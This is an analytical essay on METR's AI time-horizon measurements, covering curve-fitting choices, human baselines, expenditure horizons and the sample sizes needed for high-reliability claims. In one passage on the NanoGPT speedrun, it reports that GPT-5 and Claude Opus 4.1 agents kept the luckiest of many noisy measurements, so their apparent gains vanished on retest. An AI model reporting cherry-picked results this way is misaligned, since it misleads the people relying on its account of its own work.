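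That result comes almost entirely from extending a curve whose shape METR chose in advance, not from data about 99% success. METR has tried several other shapes, and they give very different 99% horizons even when they pass through the same 50% and 80% horizons. A Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at about 2.5 seconds. A Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% far more slowly, puts it at much less than a billionth of a second. If the agent fails 2% of the time even at the easiest tasks, it has no 99% horizon. Since all of these curves match at 50% and 80%, we can't tell from those two horizons which curve is right.

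### How far the figures depend on METR's assumptions

In March 2026 METR published a check of its statistical method after finding a mistake in it. The fitting program had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, most of the evidence lies at task lengths below the 50% horizon, and a flatter curve through that evidence reaches 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It generally raised 80% horizons, so the figures of 25 minutes for GPT-5 and 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, calculated before the correction, are probably somewhat too low.

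A larger problem is that models occasionally fail at tasks that should be trivial, and the logistic curve handles these failures badly. The program scores a curve by how surprising the results would be if the curve were right. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success counts ten times as heavily as one where it predicts 50%, so failures on trivial tasks lead the program to choose a flatter curve.

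METR tested how failures on short tasks affect its estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon, at 12 hours. It changed the data so that the model succeeded in every run of every task shorter than 15 minutes, then fitted the curve again. Although the change only improved the model's record, the fitted curve became steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon to 9 hours and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours. Across recent models, reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%, so METR's usual method probably exaggerates the gap between the two horizons.

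Errors in the task lengths exaggerate it further. METR estimates that four in five individual human times are within a factor of about three of the task's true length. Some tasks in the set look longer than they are, especially among the very longest, and a model that succeeds at those gets too much credit. To estimate the effect, the researcher added more random error to the lengths, watched how the horizons moved, and extrapolated backwards to what they would be with no error at all. For Opus 4.6 this gave:

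| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6.0 |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min | 5.0 |
| Logistic, same slope for every model | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 5.2 |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min | 5.5 |

Before this adjustment, the ordinary logistic curve gave a ratio of about 10. METR warns against relying on the adjusted numbers, because adding a similar amount of error sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Still, all four curves give a ratio between 5 and 6, and repeating the exercise on only METR's private tasks gives 4.4 to 5.3. Ord's model implies a ratio of 3.1. The evidence therefore favours a curve somewhat flatter than his, but the difference is much smaller than Opus 4.5's ratio of 10.7 suggests. Dividing the 50% horizon by three would overestimate the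 80% horizon, though probably by less than a factor of two.

The choice of tasks matters more than any of this. Leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the set, cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems on which the model did extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised those problems, so the scores look genuine. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

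The time a task takes a human may also not be a good measure of its difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that the assumption held fairly well for most task lengths but failed between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

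This particularly affects 80% horizons, because several recent ones fall inside that range. If a model succeeds at 5-minute and 25-minute tasks about equally often, a tiny change in its success rate can move its 80% horizon from one to the other. The difference between Opus 4.5's 27 minutes and GPT-5's 25 therefore means little.

### Do the two horizons grow at the same pace?

METR describes the trends at the 50% and 80% thresholds as very similar. Witkin, who thinks the whole exercise has little value, accepts in *Against the METR graph* that the rate of improvement is similar, but stresses how much shorter the tasks are at 80%.

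From one release to the next, however, the two can move quite differently:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | about 4 h |

The figures for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, come from tdo. The 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 follows from the percentages in METR's March note. Naam read the one for Mythos Preview off METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and the true value may be somewhat lower. The first three rows use METR's original tasks and the last two use its enlarged set. This difference matters because the new tasks alone raised GPT-5's 50% horizon to about 3 hours.

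Over the whole table, the 50% and 80% horizons have both increased by a factor of ten or more, though not always at the same rate. Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than tripled while the 80% horizon grew by only about a third, so at the end of 2025 it was reasonable to think that models were getting better at occasional long successes but hardly any more reliable. Over the next two releases, the 80% horizon grew roughly ninefold and the 50% horizon at least threefold.

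A comment in the forum thread that tdo started shows how misleading a short stretch of results can be. When GPT-5 came out, the commenter took its 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the forecast *AI 2027*, whose fastest curve had that horizon reaching 4 hours by the end of 2025. The commenter couldn't see how any model that year would reach eight times GPT-5's figure. That was a fair judgement about 2025, when Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes. But on Naam's reading, Mythos Preview reached 4 hours only a few months later.

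Random error probably explains much of the unevenness. METR tested its curves by hiding one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the hidden results. It predicted best when it gave every model the same slope, which suggests that the differences between models' fitted slopes are mostly noise. GPT-5's apparent lead over Opus 4.5 at thresholds above 82% is therefore probably noise too. If every model does have the same slope, the ratio between the horizons at any two thresholds is fixed, so horizons at all thresholds double at the same rate.

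The trend is more dependable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects every model equally shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The analysis couldn't rule out that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which would change the slope.

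On 20 November 2026 METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of the update. METR had already warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so it badly needed longer tasks. It added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and found that performance on work that software can check was still improving exponentially, while models were weaker where success is a matter of judgement.

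The effect of a higher threshold can also be expressed as a delay. According to Newsroom America, the task length on METR's original chart doubled about every four months. At that rate, GPT-5's factor of 5.5 is about two and a half doublings, or ten months of progress, and Opus 4.5's factor of 10.7 is about 14 months. If both trends continue, in roughly a year models should succeed 80% of the time on tasks where they now succeed 50% of the time. For a 99% threshold, Ord's model implies a delay of about two years, and a logistic curve with the common slope implies nearly three. These two figures are little more than guesses, because nobody has measured horizons at that level.

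### Is a 50% threshold too low?

Marcus objects that success half the time is no evidence of reliability. He also rejects the claim that Mythos Preview "broke" the chart by solving nearly every task METR had prepared. He argues that this was true only at the 50% threshold, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% and even more at 95%.

He is right about the room for improvement. An 80% horizon of around four hours is well within the range of METR's tasks, so METR could still measure progress at 80% after the 50% horizon had exceeded the longest tasks. That is a practical argument for giving the 80% figure more prominence, although that figure is also more sensitive to stray failures on short tasks and to which tasks METR includes.

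The 80% horizon is rising too. Marcus concedes that the 80% chart has the same general shape, though with much lower performance. The rise is good evidence that models aren't merely succeeding by luck more often on long tasks. A program that once failed half of its hour-long tasks and now fails a fifth of them has become more reliable, even if few businesses would leave it unsupervised.

But the reply doesn't cover the thresholds that worry Marcus most. METR expects horizons at thresholds above 80% to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. That follows if all models share one smooth curve, but not if they have a small risk of error unrelated to task length, such as misreading an instruction. An agent that misreads 2% of its instructions could keep doubling its 50% and 80% horizons for years without ever reaching 99% success on tasks of any length. Marcus is right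 that there are no data at 95% or 99%, and so no way to know whether those curves will keep rising.

Another reply is that people may miss a very high threshold too. METR tried capping success at 99.5%, based on research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. Someone who fails 1% of the time would only just meet a 99% threshold on tasks that take seconds, and probably wouldn't meet it on a task that takes all day. METR's task lengths don't reflect such failures, because they are based only on successful attempts. When ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%, because tasks that some people fail are harder than they appear from the successful attempts alone.

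This second point weakens any argument that uses a 99% threshold to show that AI is worse than people, because the comparison also needs a success rate for people. A hospital or bank whose work requires 99% success still has to reach it. If its own staff fall short, it needs a second person to check their work, and it would also need someone to check the work of an AI with an 80% horizon of four hours.

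## How reliable are the humans in the comparison?

The professionals METR timed on its tasks failed at many of them, so METR also has data on how often people succeed. Their success rate falls as tasks get longer, as the models' does, and METR fitted a logistic curve to each. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the human curve to work out a model's *human-relative horizon*, the length of the longest task at which the model is still more reliable than these people.

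### Where the two curves cross

The post writes the curves for people and for models in the same form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·log₂ d))

Here *d* is the length of the task in minutes. The intercept *a* sets the success rate on one-minute tasks. The slope *b* is negative and determines how much each doubling of length reduces the odds of success. METR's human baseline has an intercept of 2.55 and a slope of −0.39. Its 50% horizon is about 98 minutes and its 80% horizon only about 8 minutes. The fitted curves give these success rates:

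| Task length | METR's human baseline | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 67% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 39% | 53% |
| 8 hours | 29% | 26% | 43% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% | 33% |

Two curves cross at the length where a + b·log₂ d has the same value for both. Writing a_h and b_h for the human intercept and slope, this means:

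a + b·log₂ d = a_h + b_h·log₂ d

Solving for *d* gives:

human-relative horizon = 2^((a_h − a)/(b − b_h))

GPT-5 has an intercept of 4.1 and a slope of −0.58, so the exponent is −1.55 divided by −0.19 and the horizon is about 285 minutes. With the post's unrounded parameters, it is 269 minutes, or about four and a half hours. GPT-5 is more reliable than the human baseline on tasks shorter than that and less reliable on longer ones. At that length, both succeed only just over a third of the time.

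Neither a 50% nor an 80% threshold would locate that point. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 137 minutes, but METR's professionals succeeded only about 45% of the time on tasks of that length, so failing half of them does not mean that a system is worse than a professional.

### Nearly parallel curves

For Claude Opus 4.5 the formula gives 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. The model's slope is almost the same as the human one, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. If Opus 4.5's slope were steeper by 0.02, with the same intercept, the curves would cross at about 15 months. The post warns against taking the figure literally. The figure also predates March, when METR (2026) corrected the mistake that had made the models' curves too flat. The data do support the claim that Opus 4.5 beat the existing human baseline, on average, at every task length METR had tested.

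The near-match between the slopes may be an accident. Fithian confirmed METR's finding that one common slope predicts results better than separate ones, on all but one of 12 measures. If Opus 4.5 had GPT-5's slope and kept its own 50% horizon, its curve would cross the human curve at about 42 hours. The model would still outperform humans on tasks shorter than that, which include almost all of METR's, but humans would do better on longer ones.

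A common slope would also change what the trend means. In the post, human-relative horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizons doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The post argued that growth was probably faster than exponential, because a model whose slope reached the human slope would have an infinite horizon. Before Opus 4.5 came out, the post projected that AI would overtake the existing baseline at all task lengths in about September 2026.

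If every model had GPT-5's slope, however, models could improve only by raising their intercepts. Each doubling of the 50% horizon would produce roughly three doublings of the human-relative horizon, because GPT-5's slope is about three times the difference between its slope and the human slope. Most of the faster growth would result from the fact that both curves slope, and no model would reach an infinite horizon.

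### What if people are better than the baseline?

The post also models stronger, hypothetical groups of people, keeping their intercept at 2.55 but flattening their curve so that they do better on long tasks. The next table shows how far this moves the human-relative horizon. The post gives the GPT-5 figure in the first row and the first two Opus 4.5 figures, and the others follow from the same curves.

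| Human success rate at 16 hours | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (METR's fitted curve) | 269 min | 444 billion min |
| 50% | 29 min | 36 min |
| 80% | 10 min | 6 min |

People who succeeded half the time at 16-hour tasks would beat Opus 4.5 at anything longer than 36 minutes. The first and second rows use the same results for the model, so a claim that Opus 4.5 is more reliable than software professionals depends almost entirely on how good one thinks METR's contractors were.

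The second row also partly supports using the 80% threshold. Both models' curves cross the curve for these stronger people at a success rate of 77% to 79%, so the models' 80% horizons, 25 minutes for GPT-5 and 27 for Opus 4.5, would be fair approximations of their human-relative horizons. Those 80% horizons are far too short if the comparison is with the people METR actually measured.

### Why METR distrusts its own baseline

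According to the post, METR plays down its human success rates because it thinks the contractors had too little incentive to succeed. METR asked them to finish as quickly as possible. A contractor stuck after five hours may reasonably give up and move on to the next task, but an employee responsible for the result usually has to keep going.

In a later note on the limitations of its original paper, METR gives two further reasons for caution. The contractors were skilled, but top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. The contractors also often failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task, so METR left failed attempts out when it calculated task lengths. Any such failures that remain in the human success curve make people look less able than they are.

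In 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, METR's curve predicts 22 successes and 78 failures. Discarding irrelevant failures would raise the success rate to 50% only if about 56 of the 78 were irrelevant, which seems too many. But if better incentives and stronger engineers also added some successes, 50% would be plausible.

The models get help that people don't. Before the main test, METR tries each model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses the software that will run the model, and adjusts that software to remove spurious failures. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but the comparison favours the model if nobody also removes the spurious human failures.

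Human data is also scarce for long tasks, where the comparison is closest. In its January update, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Fithian says that tasks typically have about four human attempts each and that 29% have no valid human time. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original set had just 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours long. GPT-5's crossing at four and a half hours is just beyond that range, so a handful of tasks could change it a lot.

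Witkin calls METR's human sample "exceedingly small" and biased towards the researchers' own peers. The sample is small, but the bias could work in either direction. Most of the contractors attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they may well be better than the average programmer, which would make the models look worse. Weak incentives would make the models look better. Naam reports an estimate that an expert on familiar work may be up to ten times as fast as METR's times suggest.

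### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats the time humans take on each task as exactly known, even when it comes from two or three people or from an expert's guess. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another reanalysis, did the same because its author lacked the raw data. The author warned that this assumption made the uncertainty ranges too narrow and that the effect "could be a big deal".

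In November 2026 ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in the human times made the confidence intervals around the models' horizons 14% wider. Random errors in the human times therefore add little to intervals that were already very wide. METR's interval for Opus 4.5, for instance, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Systematic errors matter more. According to METR's note, using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would make tasks about 25% longer, and counting failed attempts would lengthen them further. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put GPT-5's human-relative horizon anywhere from about 2 hours to more than 10.

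An error in the estimated task times doesn't change whether the model or the humans come out ahead. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, the human curve and the model's curve both shift by the same amount. They cross at a different number of minutes, but on the same tasks and at the same success rate. An error in the human *success rate* is much more serious for the relative standard, because it moves only the human curve. Settling whether the model is more reliable than people would therefore require better-motivated human participants, though better timing would still make the horizons more accurate.

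### The 80% requirement for an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, uses METR's 80% horizon to predict when AI companies will have an *automated coder*, a system that can replace a company's entire coding staff. In its model, an automated coder must have an 80% horizon of at least a certain length, which is far longer than any task METR has tested.

No one in METR's baseline comes close to that requirement. The fitted human curve gives a success rate of about 3% on tasks that take a month of round-the-clock work, or about 7% if a month means 167 working hours. A system that succeeded at a tenth of month-long tasks would therefore already outperform METR's contractors. For this reason, the LessWrong post argues against concluding that AGI is many years away just because 80% horizons may take years to reach months.

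AI Futures has a good reply, however. An AI that replaces a coding staff has to meet an absolute standard, because the company needs the software to work. Real programming teams do finish projects that last for months. They know the code, ask colleagues for help and correct their mistakes along the way. The 3% figure is very weak evidence about such teams, because it comes from people who worked alone on unfamiliar code and extends their curve to tasks dozens of times longer than any they attempted.

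The 80% figure is still hard to interpret for tasks this long. METR points out in its note that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects of that length require collaboration. It asks whether a system with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. METR's data can't answer this because none of its tasks involve working with a person over several exchanges.

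Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures, has also discussed horizons in terms of the point at which humans overtake AI. This framing supports forecasts of accelerating growth. A system as good as people at tasks of every length would have no such point, so its human-relative horizon would be infinite. A horizon can go from finite to infinite in a limited time only if its growth eventually becomes faster than exponential. METR accepts in its note that there is a good argument of this general kind.

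But the argument doesn't necessarily apply to the 80% horizon. METR's human baseline has an 80% horizon of 8 minutes, so a system that matched those people at every task length would have an infinite human-relative horizon but an 80% horizon of 8 minutes. For its 80% horizon to become infinite, its success rate would have to level off at 80% or higher as tasks got longer. The distinction has large consequences for forecasts. According to METR's note, changing the single parameter that controls the acceleration can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder in the AI Futures model from 2028 to 2050.

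### Equal time or equal money

Who wins can also depend on how much time or money each side gets. METR's RE-Bench (2024) gave AI agents and 61 human experts the same seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored about twice as high as the best agent. Those agents are now long out of date, but the reversal shows that results at one time limit aren't enough to determine which side is better. The experts could also use language models, so the study compared AI agents with people who had access to AI.

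Giving agents and engineers equal time is an odd way for a buyer to compare them, because an hour of their work can have very different prices. In July, METR (2026) therefore proposed an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a human and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent gives better value on smaller budgets, and the human on larger ones. The budget covers wages, running the model and computing power for experiments. Because METR measures the size of the improvement, it doesn't have to choose a pass mark or a success rate.

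METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two prolific contributors described how much work their improvements had taken, and METR had a language model estimate the effort behind recent improvements. Both methods produced estimates of about 16 hours of labour for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, most of those hours went into ideas that failed. The human curve therefore includes the cost of failed attempts, which METR's task lengths leave out.

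The agents started from the competition's 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds, and each run could cost around $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs, because the agents had kept the luckiest of many noisy measurements. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,300.

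At METR's estimated rate, human contributors would have produced a gain of about 4% for $10,000. Opus 4.8 was therefore competitive on a small budget and well behind on a large one. More economical software might have improved its record, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks such software would make a given gain much cheaper but would not change the horizon dramatically or raise the largest gain an agent achieves.

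This pattern also explains why running the agent twice doesn't double the gain. METR compares the work to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches works quickly until those are bare, and a second agent of the same kind has little left to pick. People work more slowly but can reach higher. An expenditure horizon exists only while agents stop making progress sooner than people do. If agents stayed ahead at every budget, the curves would never cross, and METR would need another way to describe their advantage.

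On ordinary pass-or-fail tasks, models have a much larger advantage over people when both have the same budget. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the cost of only the successful AI runs on METR's tasks with the cost of paying a person to do the same work. Time horizons still doubled about every three months when Redwood capped AI spending at one thirty-second of the human cost. At a 50% success rate, including failed runs would roughly double the AI cost per solved task, to about a sixteenth of the human cost, assuming that failed runs cost the same as successful ones.

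The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Many of METR's tasks have a definite end, and once the program passes its tests there is nothing left to improve. The speedrun is open-ended, and other people have already found the easy improvements. Neither comparison covers a person working with an agent, which is how most companies would use one. METR expects such a pair to do better than either alone if the person uses the agent wisely, but notes that in some of its earlier research people did worse with AI than without it.

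### One person or a panel

ARC-AGI-2 (2025) is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The average human participant solved about 60% of the tasks they attempted, but at least two participants solved each task, so the group as a whole scored 100%. An AI that solves 80% of the tasks does better than the average participant but worse than the group.

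The gap between the two scores can arise without any exceptional people. If ten people try each puzzle and each has a 60% chance of solving it, the chance that at least two succeed is more than 99.8%. A group score of 100% shows that humans can solve the puzzles, which helps in judging whether the test is fair, but not that any one person could solve them all.

The same calculation applies to METR's contractors. If four of them attempt a 16-hour task and each has a 22% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is up to 63%, and probably lower because some tasks will be too hard for all four. Opus 4.5 succeeds in 33% of single runs, which is better than one contractor but could be much worse than four. A fair comparison for a group of four people is the best of four runs, provided someone can recognise the good result in both cases. A company that would otherwise hire one freelancer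 should compare one person with one run.

### Standards for a human baseline

In their 2023 critique of claims about superhuman language understanding, Tedeschi and colleagues found that people and machines had sometimes answered different sets of questions. They also found that benchmark creators often gave few details about who the people were, how much they were paid or what instructions they received. The researchers recommended that benchmark creators report those details and test people and systems under comparable conditions.

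Wei and colleagues published a checklist for human baselines in model evaluations in 2025 and used it to review 115 existing baselines. They concluded that most methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm claims about differences between people and AI. Their recommendations cover everything from choosing the population and recruiting enough people to reporting the uncertainty in the results. Under STREAM (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, developers should describe their human baseline or explain why they don't have one.

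METR's baseline meets some of these demands. METR names the kind of professional it recruited, states their average experience and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models. But four attempts per task is a small sample, and some long tasks have no measured times. ErnestScribbler also had to ask METR for data to check whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the human curve is too flat, because the people who attempted short tasks would have done worse on the long ones.

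Even so, METR's baseline is better than what most tests of AI research ability offer. METR says most of these tests report no human baseline, or only a score at 8 or 40 hours. A score at one time limit can't show whether the ranking of humans and agents changes with more time. In RE-Bench, measuring people only at two hours would have suggested that the agents were better, while measuring them only at 32 hours would have suggested that the people were.

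### When people supply the answer key

On METR's software tasks, a program can check whether a run succeeded. For many other questions, such as whether a film review is positive or a scan shows a tumour, the answer key comes from people. If that key is wrong 5% of the time, a system that always gives the true answer scores 95%. The people who wrote the key would score 100%, because their mistakes count as correct, so a system that is more accurate than they are can look worse.

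In "Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers", Xu and colleagues showed that it is sometimes possible to prove that a classifier is more accurate than people without knowing the true answers. Their method sets an upper limit on the people's accuracy and a lower limit on the classifier's. If the classifier's lower limit is above the people's upper limit, the classifier is more accurate.

How often annotators agree with each other puts an upper limit on their accuracy. Suppose that every annotator is right with the same probability *p*, and that one being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. Two annotators are then both right, and therefore agree, at least *p*² of the time. If they agree on 81% of the questions, *p* can't be higher than the square root of 0.81, which is 90%. Shared mistakes would raise their agreement and make this limit too high, which lowers the risk of wrongly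 concluding that a machine is better.

The lower limit on the system's accuracy comes from how often it agrees with the majority of annotators. Agreeing with the majority differs from being right only when the majority is wrong. If the system is then at least as likely to give the true answer as to repeat the majority's mistake, its accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement. A system that agrees with the majority 93% of the time would thus be at least 93% accurate, and better than annotators who can't exceed 90%. With a finite number of questions, both the system's lower limit and the annotators' upper limit need a margin for chance.

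The comparison depends on how the system behaves when the majority is wrong, which nobody can observe directly without the true answers. The condition is plausible if human mistakes are random, because the system is unlikely to make the same ones, but it is doubtful if people share a misconception and the system learned from their answers. For example, a model trained on the labels of doctors who all overlook the same rare tumour would agree with them on those scans and be wrong. Xu and colleagues applied their method to several language tasks and concluded that, under their assumptions, some models already outperformed the average annotator.

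Less clear-cut judgements are even harder to assess. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in METR's November update fell short of human performance at scoring philosophical arguments. The method of Xu and colleagues requires every question to have a true answer, even if nobody knows it, but a philosophical argument may not have one correct score. If the reference scores in such a test come from people, a model's low result could reflect poor judgement or a different opinion, and agreement rates alone don't show which.

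## How much testing does a claim of high reliability need?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on long computer-security exercises. One is a 32-step network simulation that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed it in 3 of 10 runs. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. The observed success rate doubled, but ten runs of each version are too few to rule out that the two are equally good.

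### What ten runs can show

If every run has the same chance of success, p, and no run affects another, the success rate observed over n runs varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For ten runs at p = 50%, that is 16 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many runs.

If an experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the resulting 95% confidence intervals would contain the true success rate. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval runs from 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would occur about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare. For 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from 26% to 88%.

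Fisher's exact test compares the two versions directly. Together they succeeded in 9 of 20 runs. If they were equally good, the nine successes would be equally likely to fall on any nine of the runs. A split at least as uneven as six to three would then occur 37% of the time, so chance could easily produce a difference like that.

This doesn't show that the versions are equal. If every success rate was equally plausible before the test, there is now a 90% probability that the newer version is better. In 3 of 10 runs, the newer version also completed a second simulation that the earlier version had failed to complete. Partial scores help too, because a count of successes omits how far each model got. The earlier version completed an average of 22 steps per run, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

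Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a simpler interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is the standard deviation above, with the observed rate in place of p. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this method for tests with thousands of questions but show that it fails in small ones. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The failure is most obvious for a perfect score, where the standard error is zero:

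| Method | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus or minus 1.96 standard errors | 2–58% | 30–90% | 100–100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 7–65% | 26–88% | 69–100% |
| Wilson | 11–60% | 31–83% | 72–100% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 11–61% | 31–83% | 72–100% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the last two methods because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. The extra width is reasonable when someone has to guarantee a minimum success rate.

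### Hundreds of successes in a row

To claim high reliability, a tester needs only a lower limit on the success rate. A system with a true success rate of p has a probability of pⁿ of succeeding n times in a row. To show a rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, the tester needs a streak so long that a system at exactly 99% would have at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

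She therefore needs 299 successes and no failures. For 99.9%, she needs 2,995. A handy approximation is three divided by the highest acceptable failure rate. The test can also allow a few failures if it is longer:

| Success rate to show | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 runs | 46 runs | 61 runs |
| 95% | 59 runs | 93 runs | 124 runs |
| 99% | 299 runs | 473 runs | 628 runs |
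| 99.9% | 2,995 runs | about 4,740 runs | about 6,290 runs |

The tester has to choose the column before she starts. If she repeats the test until the system passes and reports only that pass, she can no longer claim 95% confidence. A system with a success rate of exactly 99% would have a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten 299-run tests.

Systems that exceed the requirement often fail these tests. One with a true success rate of 99.5% has a 22% chance of 299 straight successes. One with a rate of 99.9%, which fails a tenth as often as the requirement allows, has a 74% chance. A developer who wants to be confident of passing needs a system far better than the requirement, or a much longer test that tolerates some failures.

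The same calculation applies to METR's "always succeeded". Six successes in six runs of a task show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate on that task is at least 61%. In AISI's separate set of narrower security tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded every time at all six tasks that AISI estimated at eight hours or more. If those six were a random sample of such tasks, the same 61% lower bound would apply to the share of them that the model can do. AISI says that its longest tasks are too short to show how sharply the model's reliability would fall on longer ones, so the upper limit on the model's time horizon is very uncertain. AISI also limits how much text a model can process per run, because without that limit success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon.

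### Comparing two high success rates

A claim that a system is more reliable than people requires two success rates, and both are uncertain. The *power* of a comparison is its probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the approximate number of runs on each side is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Success rates | Runs on each side |
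|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 |
| 90% and 95% | 432 |
| 95% and 98% | about 585 |
| 98% and 99% | about 2,300 |
| 99.8% and 99.9% | about 23,500 |

Success rates are harder to compare when they are close to 100%, because failures are rare. If people succeed 95% of the time and an AI 98%, 585 runs each would produce about 29 human failures and 12 AI failures, and the comparison would depend on those 41 failures. Running the AI 585 times may be cheap, but 585 human attempts at an eight-hour task would take 4,680 hours and cost about $700,000 at $150 an hour. Most human baselines include far fewer attempts.

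A company may only need to show that an AI is not much worse than its staff, especially if the AI is cheaper. Statisticians call this a *non-inferiority* claim, and they call the claim that the AI is better a *superiority* claim. For non-inferiority, the whole confidence interval for the AI's advantage has to be above a negative margin that the tester chose in advance, such as −2 percentage points. For superiority, it has to be above zero.

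Suppose again that the true success rates are 98% for the AI and 95% for people. Showing that the AI is at most two points worse (a non-inferiority test) takes about 211 runs on each side, compared with 585 to show that it is better. If both true rates are 95%, the non-inferiority test takes about 1,860 runs on each side. Finding no significant difference in a small test doesn't establish non-inferiority. For example, AISI's test found no significant difference between 3 of 10 for the earlier version and 6 of 10 for the later one, but this doesn't show that the earlier version was at most two points worse.

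The margin also needs to be chosen carefully when people's success rate is close to 100%. A two-percentage-point margin allows the AI 40% more failures than people if people succeed 95% of the time, and three times as many failures as people if they succeed 99% of the time.

### What pairing by task saves

Giving both sides the same tasks can make a comparison more precise. Some tasks are hard for everyone, and comparing results task by task removes this shared difficulty. Miller gives the variance of the difference between two scores as:

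SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B

SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores, and r is the correlation between the scores across tasks. If the standard errors are equal and r is 0.5, pairing halves the variance, so half as many tasks give the same precision.

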